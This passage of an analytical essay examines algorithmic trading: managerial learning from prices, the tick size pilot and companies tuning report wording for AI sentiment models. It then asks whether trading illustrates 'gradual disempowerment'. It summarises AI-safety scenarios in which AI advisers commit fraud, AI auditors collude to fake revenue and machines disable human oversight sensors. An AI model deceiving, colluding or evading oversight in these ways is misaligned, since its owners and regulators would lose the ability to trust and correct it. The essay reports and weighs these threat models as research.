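Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, used this reasoning to test whether managers learn from prices. If a price moves because of something managers already knew, they have already acted on it, and their investment shouldn't change. The more new information the price contains, the more strongly investment should follow it. In simplified form, their regression is

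Iₜ = β₁Qₜ₋₁ + β₂(INFOₜ₋₁ × Qₜ₋₁) + controls + error

where I is a company's spending on equipment, buildings and research in a year, as a percentage of its assets. Q is the market value of its shares plus the book value of its debts, divided by the book value of its assets. INFO is the amount of private information in the price, and a positive β₂ means that investment follows the price more closely when there is more of it.

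Nobody can observe INFO directly, so the researchers used two substitutes. One is the fraction of a share's daily price movement that the market and its industry don't explain. The other is the probability of informed trading:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + ε₁ + ε₂)

Here α is the chance that private news arrives on a given day, μ is the number of orders that informed traders then send, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the usual daily numbers of buy and sell orders from other traders. If news arrives on half of all days, informed traders then send 100 orders, and other traders normally send 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders a day, PIN is 50 / 250, or 0.20. The sample average was 0.21.

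The data cover 7,268 American companies outside finance from 1981 to 2001, though the PIN data start in 1993. When Q rose by one, a company with relatively little private information in its price (the 25th percentile by the first measure) invested an extra 3.1 percent of its assets. A company at the 75th percentile invested an extra 3.7 percent, a 19 percent stronger response. With PIN, the difference was 21 percent.

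Investment followed the price less closely at companies that more analysts covered. In those years analysts got much of their information from the managers themselves, so their reports could make the price more accurate without adding anything the managers didn't know.

Both measures of private information are indirect, and the first may partly reflect bursts of senseless trading. The strength of investment's response to prices is also an imperfect measure of how much companies learn from them. The theoretical paper *How Does Price Informativeness Affect Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* finds that investment can follow the price less closely as traders' private information becomes more precise. The empirical sample also ends in 2001, so it can't show the effects of fast trading.

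### Slower prices, better guidance

The American tick size pilot provides a more direct test, because it reduced algorithmic trading in the shares of randomly chosen small companies. *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, by Ye, Zheng and Zhu, compares 766 companies with a five-cent tick and 750 with a one-cent tick. Before the pilot, an increase of one in Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, was associated with extra investment of about 1.4 percent of assets in the five-cent group. During the pilot, this response grew by 0.8 percentage points more than in the one-cent group, an increase of 58 percent. For a company with $500 million in assets, the extra investment would rise from about $7 million to $11 million.

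The managers' investment did not also follow cash flow more closely, as it should have if they had simply become better at spotting opportunities or found it easier to borrow. The effect was concentrated in companies where algorithmic trading fell most and where people's searches for company filings rose most. It also appeared in companies whose earnings depend heavily on economic growth or energy prices, which outsiders may understand better than managers do. Even companies outside the pilot began to invest more in line with the share prices of competitors that had the wider tick.

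The researchers also looked for changes in managers' beliefs. They took 749 published company forecasts of capital spending and checked whether managers later spent more than forecast if the share price had risen around the announcement. With the wider tick, a 10 percent rise in the share price was associated with spending about 7 percent above the forecast. The difference from the comparison group was only marginally significant, since few small companies publish such forecasts.

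Where algorithmic trading declined most was not random, so something else may have been the cause, as with the pilot's effect on research. Large companies may also respond less, because their managers tend to have better internal information.

Ye and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Albuquerque and co-authors that found prices took longer to reflect news under the wider tick. So the rule seems to have made prices slower but more useful to managers. A researcher who measured only speed would have concluded that the market had got worse.

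Managers changed other decisions too. *Tick Size and Earnings Guidance in Small-Cap Firms* found that companies with the wider tick published fewer earnings forecasts, apparently because investors were already finding out more for themselves. *Investor Information Processing and Cost Behavior* found that managers at these companies cut overhead costs less readily when sales fell. Managers may be more willing to pay for something that takes years to show results, such as training a sales team, if they expect investors to notice its value.

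### Company reports for machine readers

Managers who know that programs read their reports can write for those programs. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many machine readers each company could expect by tracking internet addresses that downloaded filings from the SEC's website in large batches. Half of the ten heaviest downloaders were well-known quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The paper then compares these downloads with the format and wording of 324,607 annual and quarterly reports, starting in 2004.

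Companies with more machine readers used formats that software can process more easily, with tables and numbers it can extract without errors. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with an increase of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in machine readability. Other downloads showed no such association.

Cao and colleagues tested whether companies adjust their tone for machines by using a change in 2011, when the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance. Until then, programs had often measured tone with a general Harvard dictionary, which counts words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in company accounts. The new list became standard in such programs. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started to avoid the words on the new list but not those in the old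 dictionary.

After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads went with a further drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of words that were on the new list, or about 5 percent of the average. In a report of 50,000 words, that means roughly 950 negative words instead of 1,000. Use of the negative words in the Harvard dictionary did not fall, however. Until 2011, companies with many and few machine readers had followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the new list caused the change.

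The effect is modest, and companies have reasons to limit it. Those at greater risk of lawsuits avoided negative words less, while those about to raise money avoided them more. Some managers have also tried to change how they speak. Luke Ellis, then head of Man Group, an asset manager that itself uses AI to trade, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

Avoiding certain words is less effective with language models, because they take context into account. But when Google released an early one, BERT, in 2018, companies with more AI-equipped investors again reduced their negative tone, this time as measured by BERT. The version of the study published in 2023 kept this result. BERT is far simpler than the models investors use now, so the effect may have become larger or smaller. A newer model may detect bad news despite cheerful wording, but a company can also run its draft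 through the same model and revise it until the model rates it more favorably. Cao and colleagues mention reports that some companies already test their drafts on algorithms.

A better format helps everyone who uses the data, but choosing words to get a favorable response from programs makes the share price less useful, even to the managers. If the manufacturer describes its takeover this way and the shares rise 2 percent, the managers can't tell whether investors like the deal or the programs responded to the wording.

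### Acting on a price can spoil it

Even without manipulation, people who act on a price can make it less informative. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, show why this affects bad news most. Suppose a trader learns that the manufacturer's planned takeover will reduce the value of its shares from €40 to €36. She sells short at an average of €39. If the managers go ahead, she makes €3 a share. But if her selling alerts them and they cancel, the shares return to €40 and she loses €1 a share.

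She may therefore decide not to trade, in which case the managers get no warning. A trader with good news has the opposite incentive, since her purchases encourage managers to pursue a project that makes her shares more valuable. So in the model, bad news gets into prices more slowly than good news.

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin have described a circular problem for central banks. A central bank watches bond prices to learn what investors expect, but investors base their expectations partly on what the central bank says. The more closely investors follow the bank's statements, the less the bank learns from bond prices.

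A simple formula shows the conflict. Suppose bond prices imply an inflation forecast of

p = a × s + (1 − a) × v + e

where s is the central bank's published forecast, v is the forecast traders would have made by themselves, e is noise and a is the weight traders give to the bank's words. If the bank forecasts 3 percent, traders would have forecast 2 percent and a is 0.8, the market's forecast is 2.8 percent before noise. The bank might take this as confirmation, although traders' own information pointed to much lower inflation.

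The bank knows s, so it can subtract its own influence if it also knows a. But what remains of the traders' view is small compared with the noise. The table assumes standard deviations of 0.5 percentage points for the bank's uncertainty about v and 0.2 percentage points for the noise.

| Weight on the bank's words (a) | Change in the market's forecast when the bank raises its own by 1 point | Bank's uncertainty about traders' view that the price resolves |
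|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 points | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 points | 20% |

When traders rely heavily on what a central bank says, the bank can steer the market but can't learn much from it. Traders may be right to rely on the bank, because it has good economists and sets the short-term interest rate itself. The market's forecast may then be very accurate and still contain little that the bank doesn't already know.

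A central bank learns less from prices when investors rely on its statements instead of their own research. Programs that trade on a statement within milliseconds don't change this by themselves, because speed doesn't affect how much weight investors give the statement. Automation would make the problem worse if investors stopped doing their own research on the economy, or if many of them used similar language models to interpret the same statement. A central bank can ask traders for their forecasts before it publishes its own, but traders risk no money on their answers.

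Central banks and company managers still influence prices most when they control what traders are trying to predict, such as an interest rate decision or the cancellation of a takeover. Programs can react to these decisions in microseconds, but they don't make them. Companies have less control over how programs interpret their words, and they have clearly begun to adapt to this. If managers also rely less on share prices when fast trading is heavy, as the tick size pilot suggests, they will make more investment decisions without the help of outside investors' research.

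## Is the market a system of its own or a tool that serves its owners?

When the pension fund bought its 500,000 shares, its program did what the fund's trader had asked. Every other program in the market also had an owner who chose its task and kept the profit. In that sense the market is a collection of tools. But none of the owners chose the price, and probably none planned the crash of 6 May 2010. Some researchers therefore study the market as an ecosystem, in which strategies depend on one another and together behave in ways that nobody designed.

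### Strategies that live off one another

Farmer and Skouras (2011) argue for the ecological view in *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a review for the British government's Foresight project. They co-founded a firm that used algorithms to make markets.

One of their examples involves mutual funds that keep a fixed fraction of their money in each company's shares. Suppose a €1 billion fund keeps 2 percent of its money in our manufacturer. If the shares rise 10 percent and nothing else changes, the fund has to sell almost €2 million of them to get back to 2 percent. Many such sales push the price back down, so part of the rise is predictably temporary. Pairs traders, who bet that similar shares will move back together, can sell short before the mutual funds sell, then buy the shares back afterwards. The traders profit from the mutual funds' predictable selling,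 and the funds get a worse price.

Such relationships can be written as

g = change in strategy A's return / change in the amount of money in strategy B

If more money in B helps A while more money in A hurts B, A preys on B, as the pairs traders do on the mutual funds. They compete if more money in either one hurts the other, and the relationship is mutually beneficial if it helps.

The pension fund depends on other strategies too. Its execution algorithm follows trading volume and does not assess whether the shares are worth buying below the maximum price. This is sensible as long as enough other traders judge what the shares are worth. Farmer and Skouras see little reason to expect good price discovery in a market where execution algorithms dominate, even if each one serves its client well.

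### Mispricing without a change of mind

Prices can also change because money moves between strategies. Suppose enthusiasts think the manufacturer's shares are worth €48, while value investors correctly put them at €40, and the price is roughly the average of the two estimates, weighted by each group's money. If the two groups have equal money, the price is €44. If value investors then lose money elsewhere and hold only a quarter of the total, the price rises to €46, although nobody has changed their mind about the company.

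*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates this process with three strategies. Value investors estimate what a stock is worth from its dividends and buy when it looks cheap. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Noise traders have a rough idea of value, but their optimism or pessimism can last for years. The strategies' rules never change, but each strategy's wealth grows or shrinks with its profits.

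On average, money drifted towards a balance at which all three strategies earned about 2.05 percent a year, hardly more than the 2 percent from holding the stock. In individual simulations, luck mattered far more, and even after 200 years the division of wealth was often more than 20 percent away from the balance.

The relationships between strategies also depended on how wealth was divided among them. The table shows how a strategy's average return changes, in hundredths of a percentage point, when another strategy's share of total wealth grows by one percentage point.

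| Effect of more money in one strategy on another | Near the balance | When value investors have 55% of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Trend following on value investing | +22.4 | −1.9 |
| Value investing on trend following | +15.2 | +6.9 |

Near the balance, the two strategies help each other. When value investors have most of the money, trend followers prey on them.

In one 200-year simulation, the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79 percent of the variation in volatility and 33 percent of the variation in mispricing. Volatility and mispricing were higher when trend followers were rich and lower when value investors were. Volatility was worst when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers still had plenty.

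Part of this may come from the model's settings. Value investors have a leverage limit of eight and the other strategies a limit of one, so value investors are the most exposed to sudden losses. Scholl and colleagues also fitted the percentages to the simulation they were explaining, which is easier than predicting a new one. They call it a toy model. Its time step is about a day, so it has no bearing on Johnson and colleagues' all-machine phase. The model does show that fixed rules and shifting wealth are enough to cause long periods of mispricing.

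### What builders know about their own strategies

Farmer, who wrote the Foresight review with Skouras, was chief scientist at Prediction Company, a trading firm. The firm's strategies show how much builders can know about what they build. One strategy, a form of pairs trading, predicted the two-week movements of about 1,000 shares relative to their industries. The correlation between its predictions and the results fell from roughly 15 percent in 1975 to 5 percent in 1998. Farmer and Skouras can explain where the profit came from and why it shrank as more funds traded the same way.

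They are less sure about another of the firm's strategies, which a change in disclosure rules made possible. Its correlation grew to about 5 percent over the following decade. They suspect that other investors were trading clumsily on the newly published information, but don't know exactly whose behaviour the strategy profited from.

Even when builders understand what is happening, they may not be able to control it. In August 2007, several quantitative funds, including Prediction Company, worked out the cause of their losses while the sell-off was still going on, but they could decide only whether to sell their own holdings.

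An owner may also need a long time to find out whether a strategy works at all. The number of years of results required is roughly

t = (s / S)²

where S is the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return divided by its standard deviation, and s is how many standard errors from zero the owner wants the result to be, usually two. A good strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years. A fast market maker whose ratio is close to 10, like one that Farmer and Skouras mention, needs about ten trading days. But to confirm that one strategy's ratio is 0.1 higher than another's takes about 400 years, as Scholl and colleagues point out. Owners of fast programs can therefore discard bad ones quickly, while owners of slow funds may never learn which of two managers is better.

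### What automation saved investors

Owners can benefit from a tool without fully understanding it. A pension fund's trustees can set its goals, compare its costs with other funds' and withdraw money from a manager who disappoints them. On this view, investors have little reason to care how trading programs interact, provided that the service is good and cheap.

Trading costs are the best evidence for it. Until early 2003, specialists, the New York Stock Exchange's appointed market makers, published the best quotes by hand. The exchange then automated this for one group of stocks after another, which gave trading programs faster feedback. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the staggered schedule to separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other changes. In large companies' shares, spreads narrowed, and traders who posted quotes lost less to better-informed ones. Quotes also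 became more informative, according to the published study's abstract, as cited in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011).

An early draft, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2007), found no significant effect for small companies, though the test was weaker there. It also found that the traders who supplied liquidity earned more, at least at first. The draft suggests that few firms yet had algorithms good enough to compete with the best ones. Investors paid less to trade, but the owners of the best algorithms kept some of the savings.

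Farmer and Skouras doubt that computers contributed as much to the long decline in spreads as people often assume. Spreads on the New York exchange were about 0.70 percent in 1900 and 0.035 percent for heavily traded shares by 2011, but they began to fall only around the 1970s, although technology had been improving for decades. It is also unclear whether buying 5 percent of a company has become cheaper. And if the cost per trade halves while people trade twice as much, investors as a group pay as much as before. Farmer and Skouras estimate that total trading costs on the London Stock Exchange rose during the 2000s.

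A pension fund that has to buy a given number of shares still saves money when each trade costs less, even after its losses to speed races. The rise in total costs matters more for investors who trade often because each trade seems cheap.

### When a program replaces a person

Researchers can run laboratory markets with and without algorithms, which they cannot do with the stock market. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, ran 600 markets with 220 participants. In each, eight traders bought and sold shares for 100 seconds. Partway through, everyone learned whether a share's basic value was 20 or 80 units. Five traders valued each share 10 units more than the other three did, so the group gained most when those five ended up with all the shares.

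One trader had three times the money and three times the shares of the others with the same valuation. In two-thirds of the markets, a program took this trader's place. One kind of program quoted prices to buyers and sellers, and another waited for profitable offers and took them. If a person had bid 50 units and the news then put the share's value at 20, the second kind immediately sold to that person and made a profit of 30 units.

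| | People only | Program that quotes prices | Program that takes offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | 35% | 60% | 43% |
| Trades at efficient prices | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| Other seven traders' earnings compared with people-only markets | – | No significant change | About 2% lower |

Both programs made prices more accurate and less volatile. But the program that quoted prices kept almost all of the increase in total gains it produced, and the one that took offers profited at people's expense without significantly raising the total. Participants who did poorly on a short reasoning test earned more with a program in the market, while those who did well earned less.

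The program that took offers made 49 percent more profit than the one that quoted prices. A hedge fund that cared only about its own return would choose the program that took offers, although the one that quoted prices did more for the market. If many funds choose this way, the mix of programs gets worse for other investors, even though each program serves its owner.

Each market had only one program, which limits what the experiment can show. Two programs that quoted prices might have competed and passed more of the gains on to people. The experiment also leaves out programs reacting to one another, which is the main concern of the ecological view. All information about the share was also public, so nobody had to do research.

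### Errors that many programs share

Even if trading programs serve the funds that own them, they could still misdirect investment in the wider economy. Yadav (2015) argues in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* that this follows from how firms build the programs, because a programmer has to decide in advance what a program will do, and the next few seconds are easier to predict than the next few years. Firms therefore put their effort into short-term trading, which gives investors little information about whether a company deserves money for a new factory. Preparing a program for rare crises is also expensive, so it makes sense for a firm to have it stop trading when something unusual happens.

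Programs can also misread unusual facts. Yadav repeats an example from Rishi Narang, a high-frequency trader. When Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch in 2008, Merrill's share price jumped. A program that compared the new price with past ones might have classified the shares as overpriced and sold them short, although the takeover justified the price.

Human analysts make mistakes as well, as Yadav acknowledges. How much programs' errors matter depends on how similar they are. If N equally influential programs each misjudge a share's value by a typical error σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

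σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If 100 programs each have a typical error of 10 percent and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is off by only 1 percent. A correlation of 0.25 raises that to about 5 percent, and adding another 10,000 programs hardly reduces it. Yadav thinks outsiders can't correct for such errors because firms keep their models secret and nobody can predict how a program will interact with others by studying it alone.

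The best reply is that outsiders can help correct prices without seeing the models. An investor who studies the manufacturer and concludes that its shares are worth €48 can buy them at €40 without knowing why programs have underpriced them. Share prices of S&P 500 companies also predicted earnings at least as well in the 2000s, when algorithmic trading was spreading, as in earlier decades. This suggests that automation didn't make big companies' share prices much less informative, though it can't show how informative they would have been with less automation. Investors also need enough money and patience to correct an error that many programs share. In Scholl and colleagues' model, prices are least reliable when value investors have lost their money.

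### How to test the two views

If the ecological view is right, the same program should have different effects in different surroundings. The crash of 6 May 2010 fits this, because Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how high-frequency trading firms managed their holdings that afternoon. A stricter test would use records of who traded with whom to estimate how much money is invested in each strategy and how much of it is borrowed. If those estimates predicted next month's volatility better than news and past volatility alone, regulators would have reason to track the mix of strategies. Otherwise, the ecological view would be of little practical use. Few researchers have obtained such records. Farmer and Skouras want regulators to collect them, and suggest brief trading halts when strategies become too similar or rely too heavily on borrowed money.

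Changing the instructions that owners give their programs would test whether the market is a tool that serves them. The program that sold $4.1 billion of futures in May 2010 had no price limit. If all large sellers set one and sudden crashes became rarer, owners would have changed the whole market's behaviour through their own tools. Outages that shut out fast traders would provide another test. If other investors' costs rose during an outage, the missing programs had probably been saving them money. Changes in other strategies' profits would show which of them had been making money from the fast traders.

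A market can be both a system of its own and a tool that serves its owners. *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets* describes speculators who provide a social service "without wanting" by exploiting the inefficiencies they find. Suppose cheaper trading saves a pension fund €1 million a year, but once in ten years the fund loses €5 million in a sell-off that nobody planned. It is still €5 million ahead over the decade. But the fund can't tell from ten years of its own results whether such losses happen once in ten years or once in five, and if they happen once in five, they cancel out the savings.

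## Does automated trading show how people could gradually lose influence?

A pension fund that doubted whether automated trading saved it money could hardly go back to trading by hand while everyone else used software. Some AI researchers fear that people will get stuck this way throughout society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever rebels or seizes power.

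### The argument in four steps

1. Institutions have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. Competition replaces people with machines. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide.
3. Institutions then depend less on people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are well educated or content.
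4. People find it hard to regain their influence, because their work, spending and votes no longer carry the weight they once did.

The economy still depends heavily on people. Household spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they need little tax from them.

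In their account, people could end up worse off even if every AI system followed its instructions. Markets already reward some harmful activities, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. People also can't rely on one institution to correct another's failures. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on it at the same time as it stops needing their taxes.

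The paper discusses finance only briefly. It lists trading, product recommendations and logistics as areas where people have already handed a small number of choices to algorithms. It predicts that AI will make more investment decisions and that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind. In its most extreme scenario, financial markets might move too fast for people to take part in them. It suggests, as one remedy, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets or participation in markets. The main text doesn't support any of these points with market data, so the history of trading is a fairly independent test of them.

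### Harm without a culprit

Two earlier writers had described similar dangers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals people can measure quickly, and could therefore increase people's wealth on paper without increasing their control over resources. He imagined investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers only make them believe they are succeeding.

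In Christiano's more detailed *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems choose investments using forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. One adviser program puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People penalise programs for any fraud they discover, which works for a while. But they increasingly judge the programs only by results, because they no longer understand the decisions. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. In the end the machines disable the sensors that people rely on to detect trouble. Christiano said this outcome was worse than he expected.

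On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared large-scale delegation to having 100 billion employees. In his comparison, the employees have become more powerful than the people they work for, and almost none of them want to give the work back.

Andrew Critch, who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader at the trading firm Jane Street, told a story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators no longer have a paper trail, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them satisfied. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

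In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate too. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever is faster. He calls such a process "agent-agnostic", meaning that it hardly matters who carries out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote as tkgilbert that one should look at a market's structure, such as its monopolies, regulation and unions, before particular firms.

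Critch's story has a gap, because if each company's software served its shareholders, they could tell it to slow down or pay out more money. The story works better if each board gives up some of its checks on its software because rival boards have done so, even though they would all prefer to keep them. The race for faster connections between Chicago and New York had this structure, since every firm had to pay for speed that left none of them ahead. But those firms lost only part of their profit and kept control of their programs.

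### Did investors benefit from human traders?

When people quoted prices and matched orders, they gave investors some protection that nobody had written down. A dealer who received an order to sell a $40 share for one cent would probably have asked whether it was a mistake. In May 2010, computers filled such orders, and regulators and exchanges then had to introduce price bands to replace the dealer's judgment. This is a small but clear example of the kind of protection that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to miss only after it is gone.

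Human dealers also used their position against investors. In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers colluded to keep spreads wide, and investors had to pay those spreads because they needed a dealer to trade. Competition and law did more to protect those investors than the market's dependence on people did.

### Where competition replaced people

Competition largely removed people from execution, the work of carrying out a trade someone has already decided to make. But some firms faced much stronger pressure to automate than others.

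Suppose trading by hand costs an extra 0.05 percent of the amount traded. A pension fund with €1 billion that trades half its portfolio in a year would pay an extra €250,000, or 0.025 percent of its assets, and would survive. A market maker that now earns 0.01 percent on each trade would instead lose 0.04 percent, and would soon have to close.

People have kept more of a role in deciding what to buy. In the British survey of October 2026, only 2 percent of financial firms gave any AI agent broad autonomy. Systematic funds pick shares by rule, but people wrote most of those rules. Trading history therefore supports the claim that competition can lead firms to replace people, mainly for tasks where a small difference in speed or cost decides who gets the business.

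### A market that still depends on people

Markets no longer need many people to execute trades, but they still depend on people's savings, on their research into companies and on the courts that enforce ownership. The loss of dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore only partial, so trading can't show what would happen if it were complete.

Automation has had mixed effects on investors so far. When the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes, spreads narrowed and daily share prices became less noisy. But heavy algorithmic trading seems to have discouraged some research on companies, and the races to trade at outdated prices show how machines let traders pursue an existing reward harder than they could by hand.

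Cheaper trading doesn't refute the argument either. In one of the scenarios in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people get richer for years while they lose their say in economic decisions. To test for this, researchers would have to measure who makes the decisions as well as who gains from them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

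### Stopping a market and going back

People have repeatedly used their power over automated markets. China's regulator suspended its new circuit breaker on the evening of its second failure, and American exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the crash of May 2010. Taiwan's exchange replaced its auctions with continuous trading in 2020, and it could presumably change back.

A return to trading by hand would be much harder. American investigators examined more than 17 million share trades from a single hour of the 2010 crash. If a clerk needed 20 seconds per trade, handling them all within that hour would have taken more than 94,000 clerks. Most of those trades would not exist in a manual market, because a fund could sell a large block to one dealer instead of splitting it into thousands of pieces. But exchanges would still have to hire people and train them in work that few now know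 how to do, and investors would face higher costs.

A firm that made this change alone would lose business. A government could order it for a whole country, though some trading would then move abroad. Reversing automated trading is therefore expensive and requires coordination, but people still have the legal power to do it.

### How AI managers would differ from trading programs

Several features of trading have made it easier for people to keep control. The table compares trading programs with AI agents that might choose long-term investments or run companies.

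| | Trading programs | AI that chooses investments | AI that runs companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it work within narrow rules? | Yes, with limits on price, size and speed | Partly, with limits on what it may buy | Hardly, since it has to hire, borrow and negotiate |
| Do people receive the profits? | Yes | Yes, while the law protects their ownership | On paper, but the AI may decide how much to pay out |
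| How soon can owners judge it? | Within days for a fast market maker | Often only after decades | Profits each quarter, other effects much later |
| Can people stop it cheaply? | Yes, for minutes or days | Usually, by freezing its portfolio | No, if customers depend on its products |

The time needed to judge results could be a serious problem with AI investors. Suppose an AI fund earns an average of 6 percent a year and a human-run fund earns 5 percent. Over 40 years, €100 grows to about €1,030 in the AI fund and €700 in the other, so savers have a strong reason to switch. But if the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average gap is only 0.2 standard deviations. Confirming that the AI is better, at a threshold of two standard errors, would then take about (2 / 0.2)² = 100 years. Savers would have to switch before the results could confirm that the AI is better,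 and they would notice just as slowly if it became worse.

A program can earn small profits for years by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong, so daily results can hide some faults. But they let a trading firm discover many others quickly. Knight Capital, for example, knew within an hour that its program had failed.

Ownership may also protect people less than it seems. Each share usually carries a vote, but voting takes time. A pension fund with shares in 1,500 companies that each hold ten votes a year would need 2,500 hours to spend ten minutes on each vote, more than one employee can work in a year. If the fund leaves these votes to AI, it still owns the shares but has handed over its means of controlling the companies. If those companies' AI managers then reinvest every euro, the fund's wealth could grow on paper without giving it any money to spend. The fund could sell its shares, but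 only if another investor still expects to gain from owning them.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which Millidge argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, and people still controlled property law, so the example is better evidence that owners can fall behind than that machines will replace them.

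### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose influence for counting only the feedback that makes things worse. People also organise against technologies they feel threatened by. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger job protection than the United States, and China's government can control companies more directly, so he doubts that people would lose influence everywhere at once.

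His term "social singularity" describes a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. For example, a government might restrict AI managers because voters fear them, even though few companies use them yet.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss taxes on AI, mandatory human oversight and international agreements. But they treat these mostly as proposals and hardly consider how likely people are to demand them. They also expect that firms will evade any limit that costs them much money, and that countries that hold back will fall behind. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that people could lose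 influence gradually for a long time before unrest breaks out.

Automated trading partly supports Jedlička, because people did push back, and in different ways in different countries. American regulators and exchanges changed their rules after the crashes of 1997, 2010 and 2015. China restricted high-frequency trading more than the United States or Europe did.

But they pushed back mainly against sudden, visible damage. Price bands and halts make crashes less harmful, but programs still execute the trades. Their response to slow damage was weaker. The American tick size pilot seems to have revived research on small companies, but it remained a two-year experiment. If AI gradually took over investment decisions without causing a crash, there might be no single event that made people demand change. Trading is also a weak test of whether people would resist AI en masse, because automating it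 threatened far fewer jobs than AI might.

### Tasks, understanding and authority

The clearest loss for people in trading is of tasks, since computers now do most of the quoting, matching and order splitting. But people don't necessarily lose influence when they lose these tasks. The pension fund's committee chose the manufacturer's shares and decided how much to buy, and it would have had no more influence over the price if a clerk had placed the 2,500 orders by hand.

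The evidence on whether people still understand markets is less clear. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which very few people understand the most important areas of life, and considered this a likely setting for a loss of control. Parts of finance resemble it. Regulators needed months to explain a crash that lasted minutes, and most British financial firms rely on their suppliers' assurances about important AI systems. But newspapers now explain a larger share of large daily price moves than they did when people did all the trading. Automation has made events that unfold in seconds harder to follow without making the market as a whole harder to understand.

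There is much less evidence that people have lost authority. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines military leaders whose automated forces ignore their orders. The equivalent in finance would be programs that keep trading after a regulator orders a halt, or an owner who can't change a program's instructions. Neither happened in the American crashes of 2010, 2015 or 2020. Knight Capital's staff were slow to stop their faulty program, but it didn't resist them. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker, but no regulator ever had the power to impose one on all of them, so people haven't lost that power to machines.

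People who keep formal authority over markets can still lose influence if they no longer understand how those markets work. A regulator may be able to stop every trading program in the country without knowing which one is at fault or when it is safe to restart the others. If regulators then rely on AI for advice, they could keep all their current legal powers but have no independent way to decide when to use them.
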